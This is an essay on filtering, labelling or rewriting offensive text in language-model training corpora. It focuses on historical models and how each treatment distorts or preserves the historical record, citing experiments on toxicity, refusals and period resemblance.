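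The filtered models could still use the missing information when the researchers put it in the prompt, because filtering had removed that knowledge but not their general ability to reason about a text. Adding a safeguard after training helped with this weakness. The two worked best together, though no combination resisted every attack.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, by Rathi and Radford, tests filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. One version left the medical tokens in the text but did not train the model to predict them. The other replaced them with a placeholder.

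An unfiltered model needed only about one seven-thousandth of the computing to predict medical text as well as the largest model trained with the words hidden, and about one-thirtieth to match the largest model trained with document filtering. The effect of hiding the words grew with model size, which matters because the developers most worried about misuse have the largest models. On multiple-choice questions from medical exams, the filtered models did little better than guessing, while their results in most other subjects hardly changed.

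This kind of filter would solve one problem with the newspaper page, because it could remove the remark about the Italian character and leave the text about the train, the reservoir and the grain prices.

Rathi and Radford also found that ignorance of a subject doesn't always make a model harder to control, which seems to contradict Li and colleagues. They trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model that had never seen the medical words refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary ones. The model with document filtering refused ordinary questions nearly as often as medical ones.

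### Why facts may be easier to remove than manners

O'Brien and colleagues suggest a way to reconcile these results. They suspect that filtering can reliably remove *knowledge*, which is precise and comes from a small number of documents, but not *propensities*. Propensities are behavioral tendencies, such as toxicity or a willingness to go along with harmful requests, that don't require precise knowledge.

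The notice about the Italians shows why this is plausible. To write it, a model needs to know that Italians exist, what "idle" and "quarrelsome" mean, and how to form a sentence like "The badger is by nature shy." Harmless text is full of all these, so a filter can make the model less likely to combine them but can't stop it from learning them. That may be why even Welbl and colleagues' most strictly filtered model continued many toxic prompts with toxic text. A specialised question in biology is different because answering it requires a particular fact, and if the filter removes the few documents that state it, the model has no other way to learn it.

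Rathi and Radford explain their result on refusals along similar lines. A model that has never seen medical words can learn the easy rule of refusing whenever it meets something unfamiliar. That rule doesn't work for offensive text, which mostly consists of familiar words, so the model has to judge how the words are being used. A further test supports this explanation. Their filtered models could tell medical text from other text nearly as well as an unfiltered model, but they struggled with finer distinctions within medicine, such as telling neurology from infectious disease. With offensive text, fine distinctions matter most, such as the difference between a nativist pamphlet and a historian quoting it.

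O'Brien and colleagues also examined filtered models from Maini and colleagues' project. Unlike the models trained without dangerous biology, these did not consistently resist further training better than unfiltered models. This fits the proposed distinction between removing facts and removing a manner of writing, but the projects also differed in model size, filter and test. Nobody seems to have removed both from the same model's training data with equal care.

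Another possible explanation is that toxicity filters are worse than the filters for biology and medicine. Medical text is full of distinctive terms, while politely worded bigotry can look like ordinary text. If a toxicity filter misses texts like the notice, the model still learns from them, and the experiment shows only that partial removal fails. A much better filter might keep a model from learning offensive behavior, as the biology and medicine filters kept models from learning facts. This objection has some force, but it doesn't help developers, who have to choose among existing classifiers.

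The distinction between facts and manners is also blurred, because some bigotry depends on particular knowledge, such as an obscure slur, a forged quotation, or the details of a conspiracy theory about a small religious sect. Filtering could work well on this material because few documents contain it. The model then couldn't repeat the slander from memory, but it also couldn't recognise it when a user brought it up. That might be a good trade-off for a children's homework helper, but it would make a model that moderates online discussion worse at its job.

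*IF-GUIDE* gives the best evidence that a developer can make a model less toxic during pretraining. Its method penalises the model for predicting toxic tokens. This cut toxicity up to tenfold compared with untreated models, and up to threefold compared with correction methods such as DPO. Both veiled hostility and open abuse fell. But the method needs offensive text in the corpus to train the model against, and in that respect it is more like SafeLM's refusals than a filter.

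### Combining removal with later training

Developers can filter a corpus and still rely on post-training to shape the model's behavior. For Beam, Reflection filtered the corpus, trained two models from the same base, one for general ability and one for safety, and then trained the final model to imitate both. This makes sense if knowledge and behavior need different treatment. Filtering can keep out personal data and dangerous details, which are hard to remove later, while safety training teaches the model how to behave.

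On this view, the case for removing offensive text is weaker than the case for removing dangerous knowledge, at least for a chatbot that will get thorough post-training. The experiments give no reason to expect a strict toxicity filter to add much safety, and they suggest it may make the model worse at understanding offence. The evidence that filtering slightly reduces safety is not strong either, because it comes from models with fewer than 2 billion parameters, and much of it is based on text from a single message board.

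The argument for leaving offensive text in is weaker if the developer plans to publish the base model without post-training. Li and colleagues' 4chan model was safer only after correction, and people who download a base model get it uncorrected. Most of the benefit therefore goes to those who will correct the model afterwards. A historian may want the uncorrected version, because correction would also change how the model writes about the past.

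## What each choice does to the historical record

A historian who asks for an uncorrected model wants one that is faithful to the past, but "faithful" can mean different things. A corpus can be *complete*, containing everything that survives from a period, in its original wording. A model can *resemble* the period, writing as people wrote then and reproducing their prejudices about as often as they expressed them. A corpus or a model can also give a *true* account of what happened and what people were like.

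These aims can conflict. The *Chanson de Roland*, an eleventh-century French epic, describes a real battle. *The Song of Roland*, an online introduction to the poem, explains that Basques defeated the rear guard of Charlemagne's army in 778. In the poem, the attackers are 400,000 Muslims. A complete corpus of medieval French would include the poem, but a model that imitated it well would get the battle wrong. The notice about the forty Italians has the same problem on a smaller scale, since it is good evidence about the newspaper but no evidence about Italians.

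A model can resemble a period while making claims that nobody in the period made. Kocur asked the largest of the Polish historical models (models trained only on text written before a chosen date) when the Berlin Wall fell. It answered 1896 and described the fall as a building collapse that killed a crown prince.

Resemblance is the easiest of these aims to measure. Kocur tested it with 14 words from the period, such as those for a telegraph and a horse-drawn cab, and 14 later ones, such as those for a computer and a smartphone. Each word came at the end of a short sentence. Kocur measured how much it surprised each model, in bits per byte:

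$$\text{bits per byte} = -\frac{\log_2 p_\theta(\text{word} \mid \text{sentence so far})}{\text{length of the word in bytes}}$$

A byte is roughly one letter, and a lower figure means that the model found the word easier to predict.

| Model | Period words | Later words |
|---|---|---|
| Kocur's historical model (349 million parameters) | 0.89 | 3.95 |
| Bielik, a modern Polish model (1.6 billion) | 1.39 | 1.26 |
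| papuGaPT2, a modern Polish model (124 million) | 1.50 | 1.22 |

The historical model typically gave later words about an eighth of the probability per byte that it gave period words ($2^{-3.06} \approx 0.12$). The modern models gave later words a slightly higher probability per byte than period words.

Spelling gave a similar result. Polish newspapers before 1918 spelled certain words two ways, and later rules kept only one. The historical model used the surviving spelling 27% of the time, close to the 33% in period text that Kocur had kept out of training. The modern models used it more than 95% of the time. When prompted with four period passages that contained only the discarded spelling, they still used the surviving one 45% and 77% of the time, compared with 3% for the historical model. Prompting a modern model to imitate old text is therefore a poor substitute for training a model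 on old text.

### Why modern classifiers misjudge old text

Before a developer can remove, label or rewrite offensive passages, a classifier has to find them. Pleias says it had trouble with existing classifiers partly because ideas about acceptable language have changed so much over the centuries.

Scanning errors are one cause. Nearly all historical text comes from scanned pages that a program has converted into characters, and the results can be hard even for people to read. Levine and colleagues cite talkie's copy of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, in which "Because" has become "J)ecause". Kocur tried to correct 20 short passages from the Polish corpus by hand. In 11 of them, only 0.68% of the characters were wrong. The other 9 could not be corrected, for instance because the program had run two columns together line by line. If the program merges a murder report with an account of a church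 picnic in this way, the classifier has to assess sentences that combine parts of both.

Newer scanning programs, which use language models, make fewer errors of this kind but can add text of their own. Levine and colleagues found that such programs tend to invent modern facts. In *Institutional Newspapers Pipeline*, Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues (2026) describe converting old newspapers from the Boston Public Library. Their program correctly filled in the missing letters of "storage" in a damaged advertisement, but they warn that the same kind of guessing can introduce mistakes. Another of their programs, which picks out the names of people and places, occasionally mistakes a derogatory term for a name.

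Some words have also changed their meanings, such as "bitch", which old newspapers used for dogs. Other changes are subtler. *History LLMs*, by Göttlich, Loibner and Voth, mentions a project that traces several meanings of "race", some biological and some social, in British scientific writing of the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. A classifier trained only on modern usage could misclassify many of those texts.

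The most serious classifier errors involve prejudice expressed without slurs. The *Chanson de Roland* is full of such prejudice. *La Chanson de Roland*, an introduction to the poem, describes its demonization of people from the Middle East and Africa and the conversion of a people under threat of death. Demeles (2026), in *Responsible AI and the Middle Ages*, ran the multilingual version of Detoxify on 2,605 sentences of a modern French translation. The classifier caught some open threats and insults but consistently missed the poem's misrepresentation of religion, its forced conversions and its racism against Black people.

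The translation is in modern French, so archaic spelling can't explain these misses. Part of the reason may be that Demeles scored the poem sentence by sentence. A sentence about a baptism looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know that the alternative was death. Demeles argues that developers need test sets of historical text that people have labelled for this purpose.

Large modern language models know some history and can read a whole passage, but they can still disagree widely about which texts are prejudiced. Kocur gave five of them, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, a written definition of prejudice and 301 texts by the Polish model, each of which mentioned a national, ethnic or religious group. The most lenient judge called 6.3% of the texts (about 19) prejudiced, and the strictest called 39.9% (about 120) prejudiced. Each judge's own rate was much more consistent, moving by no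 more than 1.7 percentage points when Kocur repeated the test after changing the instructions on incomplete texts for four of the five.

Kocur also read 27 of the texts and compared the judges' verdicts with Kocur's own using Cohen's kappa, a measure on which 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The judges scored between 0.07 and 0.47, but Kocur had found only 3 of the 27 texts prejudiced, so one changed verdict could move a score by more than 0.1. The sixfold gap between the judges is the stronger evidence. A developer who used the strictest judge to decide which passages need a warning would mark about six times as many as one who used the most lenient.

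### The case for keeping everything

Historical models provide the best argument for leaving old text alone. Göttlich and colleagues point out that a historian of the Munich Agreement of 1938 can't forget the war and the Holocaust that followed, and that a model trained on modern text also contains this knowledge. They built Ranke-4B, a family of models whose training data excludes later events. They hope such models will let researchers measure attitudes and beliefs further back in time.

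Suppose a researcher uses a language model built to represent 1913 to estimate how Americans felt about Italian immigrants. If the developer had removed every hostile notice from the corpus, the model's answers would probably suggest more tolerance than the newspapers of the time showed. The researcher couldn't detect this from the answers, because they would look the same whether the period was tolerant or the hostile text had been filtered out.

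These models are also poor sources of facts, which makes their resemblance to the period more important. Luo and colleagues asked several of them about events from before their cutoff dates. To pass the strict version of the test, a model had to give the right year and a correct detail that was not in the question. The better of the two conversational versions of TypewriterLM, the model from 1913, passed for 6.2% of the events, and talkie's conversational version passed for 34.5%. Historians can look up what happened in other sources. The models are more useful for studying how people wrote and thought, and filtering damages that use most.

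The Polish models repeat the prejudices of their sources, which Kocur takes as evidence that the models have learned how people of the period wrote. Kocur calls this output a hazard but argues that suppressing it would make the models less valuable for the historical research they are meant to support.

Given the prompt "The Jewish question in Galicia", in the spelling of the time, the Polish model with 107 million parameters produced a stock figure of the antisemitic press, the Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness and is unfit for public office. The model with 349 million parameters wrote in the style of a population study of the period, but it put the number of foreign Jews in Galicia at about 700,000 and, three lines later, the number of all Jews there at 82,000. As Kocur notes, the prompt named the subject, so the example shows only that someone can draw out such writing.

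Kocur's neutral openings, described earlier, show how often prejudice appears unprompted. An estimated 1% of all continuations are prejudiced, but that estimate rests on only 3 texts, so the true rate could be from about 0.4% to 3%.

This screen shows that the model has kept some of the period's prejudice, but not whether the amount matches real period text. To find out, Kocur would have to count prejudice in that text by the same method, as the spelling test did for spelling. A small model may exaggerate common stereotypes because they are easy to learn, or miss subtle ones. Until someone makes that comparison, how often the model voices a prejudice isn't a reliable estimate of how often newspapers printed it.

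The argument for keeping everything is also stronger for some research than for others. Levine and colleagues want to know whether talkie can learn to write computer programs from a few examples, or arrive at inventions made after 1930. Removing the most bigoted pages would probably have little effect on either question, but it would have a large effect on a study of attitudes to immigrants.

### Whose past survives in print

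An unfiltered corpus also gives an incomplete picture of the past. Göttlich and colleagues report that Ahmad, a speaker at a workshop they organised, argued that historical models depend on which documents survived, which ones institutions scanned and which languages dominate. Such models can therefore reproduce old hierarchies while seeming to be neutral reconstructions.

The effect can be very large. If a group $g$ wrote $n_g$ texts, and each had a probability $s_g$ of surviving and reaching the corpus, the group's expected share of the corpus is roughly

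$$\frac{n_g\, s_g}{\sum_h n_h\, s_h}$$

Suppose newspapers printed 20 items about the laying of the reservoir pipe, and the Italian labourers wrote 80 letters home about it. If half the newspaper items reach the corpus but only one letter in a hundred does, the corpus will contain about 25 newspaper items for every 2 letters. The labourers wrote 80% of the original texts but only about 7% of those in the corpus.

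Real corpora are just as lopsided. Luo and colleagues got 97.68% of TypewriterLM's training text from Harvard's library. Nearly all of it is books, mostly from the United States. They call the result "one possible 1913 worldview". In the Polish corpus, 78.6% of the text comes from one digital library in Kraków. The corpus contains nothing from the Polish National Library's online collection, because the library's server refused access when Kocur collected the text. According to Kocur, that collection holds the best newspapers of the period.

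*Gazeta Lwowska*, a newspaper from Lwów, used the later standard spelling in 5% of cases, while *Dziennik Polski*, from the same city, used it in 98%. What a model learns about spelling in Lwów therefore depends on which newspapers a library scanned. Prejudice probably varied between newspapers too.

Even a corpus that nobody has filtered for offence has been cleaned in some way. Kocur's program dropped lines in which too few words were made of letters, because these were usually scanning errors. The dropped lines contained about half of all the digits in the text, so the corpus is short of price lists and tables.

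These are good reasons to doubt anyone who claims that an unfiltered corpus represents its period, but they do little to justify removing offensive text, because deleting hostile notices doesn't recover labourers' missing letters. If a filter deleted half of the newspaper items about the reservoir, the letters' share of the corpus would rise from 7% to 14%, but the corpus would understate the hostility that the labourers faced. A better remedy is to look for the missing sources, such as letters and the immigrant press, and to state where the rest of the corpus came from.

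### How modern text gets back in

A model pretrained only on old text can still pick up modern habits in post-training. Levine and colleagues tried to avoid this by making talkie's first example conversations from old etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks and encyclopedias. But they also had Claude judge talkie's replies, and then trained it on conversations with Claude. Claude's average rating rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. After such training, a smaller, earlier talkie answered in listicles, a format common on the modern web.

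Opinions could change in the same way. Claude was rating how well talkie followed instructions, but a judge trained to avoid bigotry may well give higher scores to replies without any. talkie would then learn to stop expressing the attitudes that a historian wants to study. The team hopes to use historical models as judges in future, which would remove this influence if those models are good enough at judging.

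Luo and colleagues tried a stricter method that keeps out modern vocabulary. TypewriterLM's example replies could contain only words from a source passage written before 1913, plus a short list of common words such as "the" and "this". But a modern model still helped select which question-and-answer pairs went into training, so its choices could affect which period opinions TypewriterLM learned to give. The researchers acknowledge that social values from after 1913 may have leaked into TypewriterLM and that such leaks are hard to detect.

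Modern text can get into the corpus too, often through editors' notes. *Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026) describes a model of classical Chinese that was supposed to contain no knowledge from after 1840. Many of the old texts exist online only in twentieth-century editions, which mix in editors' notes written in the same style. Liu trained a first model before discovering how much later material the corpus contained. When Liu gave it the start of a definition of "fire-wheel carriage", an old term for a train, it continued with "what is now called a train". A later model, trained on a cleaned corpus, attributed the name to the force of fire.

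The first model seems to have learned to explain the past from a modern editor's point of view. This example is only suggestive, because Liu chose it for illustration and the two corpora differed in other ways. A small amount of modern text may do little harm. The cleaned corpus still contains some, including 2,741 notes by a 1924 editor in one medical book, and none of Liu's tests of the model revealed it.

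### How the treatments compare

The table shows what each treatment would do to a historical corpus:

| Treatment | Original wording stays | Modern text added | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | No | None | Needs a list of what the developer removed |
| Written warning | Yes | A few sentences per passage | Delete the warnings, if they are clearly marked |
| Label | Yes | One symbol | Delete the labels |
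| Rewriting | No | Much or all of the passage | Needs a copy of the original |
| Correction after training | Yes | None in the corpus, some in the post-training | Use the base model |
| Separate subset | Yes, in the subset | None | Put the parts back together |

*Filtering* leaves gaps that users of the corpus can't detect. Someone who searches it and finds no hostile notices can't tell whether the newspaper printed none or the developer deleted them. The classifier's mistakes would also distort the record. If it flagged murder reports but missed polite bigotry, the past would look less violent, but much of its prejudice would remain.

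Two changes would reduce the damage. The developer could publish a list of the deleted items, as Kocur did for 3,733 documents that were duplicates or seemed to contain text from after 1918. The developer could also delete smaller pieces of text. Cargnelutti and colleagues divided each newspaper page into separate items, 56 per page on average. A filter applied to these items could delete the notice about the Italians and keep the grain prices, though it would also delete the sentence about the train.

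A newspaper page deleted from a training corpus still exists in the library. But Cargnelutti and colleagues point out that the existing digital text of many newspaper collections is so poor that people can use it only for rough keyword searches. A new corpus made for training models may therefore be the best searchable text historians have. If a developer filters the only good copy, the gaps will mislead historians as well as skew the models trained on it.

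*Written warnings* keep the original words but add many new ones. The sample warning near the start, for the notice about the Italians, has 35 words, and the notice itself has 31. This hardly matters in a model meant for general use, because its corpus is already full of modern text. But it defeats part of the purpose of a historical model, because a warning that calls the notice an ethnic stereotype is the kind of modern footnote its builders try to keep out. Levine and colleagues count later introductions and footnotes as contamination, and Luo and colleagues removed even library ownership stamps.

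A developer could keep the warning in the training text but exclude it from the loss. The warning could still influence what the model learns from the passage, but the model would not be directly trained to write like a modern commentator.

*Labels* add the least to the record, since a single symbol carries no modern vocabulary and a simple program can remove it, but the judgement behind them is still modern. A historian who asked a model trained on labelled text for "good" text would get only the kind that a present-day classifier had rated as good, which would exclude murder reports if the classifier mislabelled them as abuse. Asking for both kinds of text would avoid this only if the model reproduced their original proportions. A label giving the newspaper and the year would raise fewer problems, though it wouldn't mark the text as offensive.

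*Rewriting* damages the record most because it replaces the source with a new text. In 1920 a mob in Duluth, Minnesota, lynched three Black men, and a photograph of the killing circulated as a postcard. When building the SafeLM corpus, Maini and colleagues had a web page about the postcard rewritten as a conversation between a parent and a child.

That suits SafeLM's purpose, because a parent can explain what happened and why it was wrong. Historians also lose very little in this case, since the web page was already a later account and the postcard survives. But much of the postcard's importance as evidence comes from people having copied it and passed the copies around. A parent can tell a child this, but the model then learns about those people's attitude from someone who condemns it, and never in the words of someone who held it.

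The same treatment would do more harm to a Duluth newspaper from the week of the lynching. It would replace what people wrote at the time with a conversation that no family of 1920 would have had in those words. A historical model trained on such conversations would portray parents in 1920 as having today's views about race. Llama's rewrite of the article about Langston turned an accusation of betrayal into praise, which shows that the changes can also reverse a writer's meaning.

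*Correction after training* leaves the corpus unchanged, and historians can still use the base model if the developer releases it. The corrected version will be less faithful, as talkie's listicles suggest. A *separate subset* also keeps the corpus complete if the publisher releases both parts and says which documents belong together. But if most people train only on the main part, most models will have the same gaps as if the publisher had deleted the rest.

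### Notices for the people who use a corpus

Another option is to put a notice on the whole collection and leave its contents unchanged. Cargnelutti and colleagues did this for their collection of 1,473,635 scanned newspaper pages published between 1795 and 1930. The notice states that some of the material is racist, sexist or otherwise offensive by today's standards, and that it remains in its original form to preserve the context and help researchers. It also warns that the collection doesn't give a balanced view of any subject, which partly answers Ahmad's objection. A second notice covers the catalogue entries, since librarians often copied offensive titles and descriptions from the originals.

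The same team's earlier collection of digitised Harvard Library books, the main source for TypewriterLM, carries almost identical notices. Both sets of notices adapt a statement by Harvard Library. They are in the documentation rather than the training text, so they add no modern words to the corpus.

Cargnelutti and colleagues searched every item in the newspaper collection for terms from lists about race, ethnicity, immigration and citizenship, and stored the matches in a separate field beside the text. They say the matches can help with finding and counting things, but warn against using them to judge what a text is like. If the lists include "Italian", the field would flag both the notice about the forty Italians and a friendly obituary of an Italian grocer. A historian could use the matches to find items to read, but a developer who deleted every item with a match would remove much of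 what the newspapers printed about immigrants, good and bad.

Warnings and toxicity scores could go in separate fields too. A developer building a chatbot could then insert the warnings before training, while the team behind a historical model could use the same corpus without them. This would take more work than a general notice, because a model or a person would still have to write each warning.

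A general notice doesn't identify which of 83 million items are offensive, and Historic England prefers notes on individual items for that reason. It also doesn't change how a model behaves. People who download the newspapers can read the notice, but people who talk to a model trained on the papers will see one only if the model's developer writes it.
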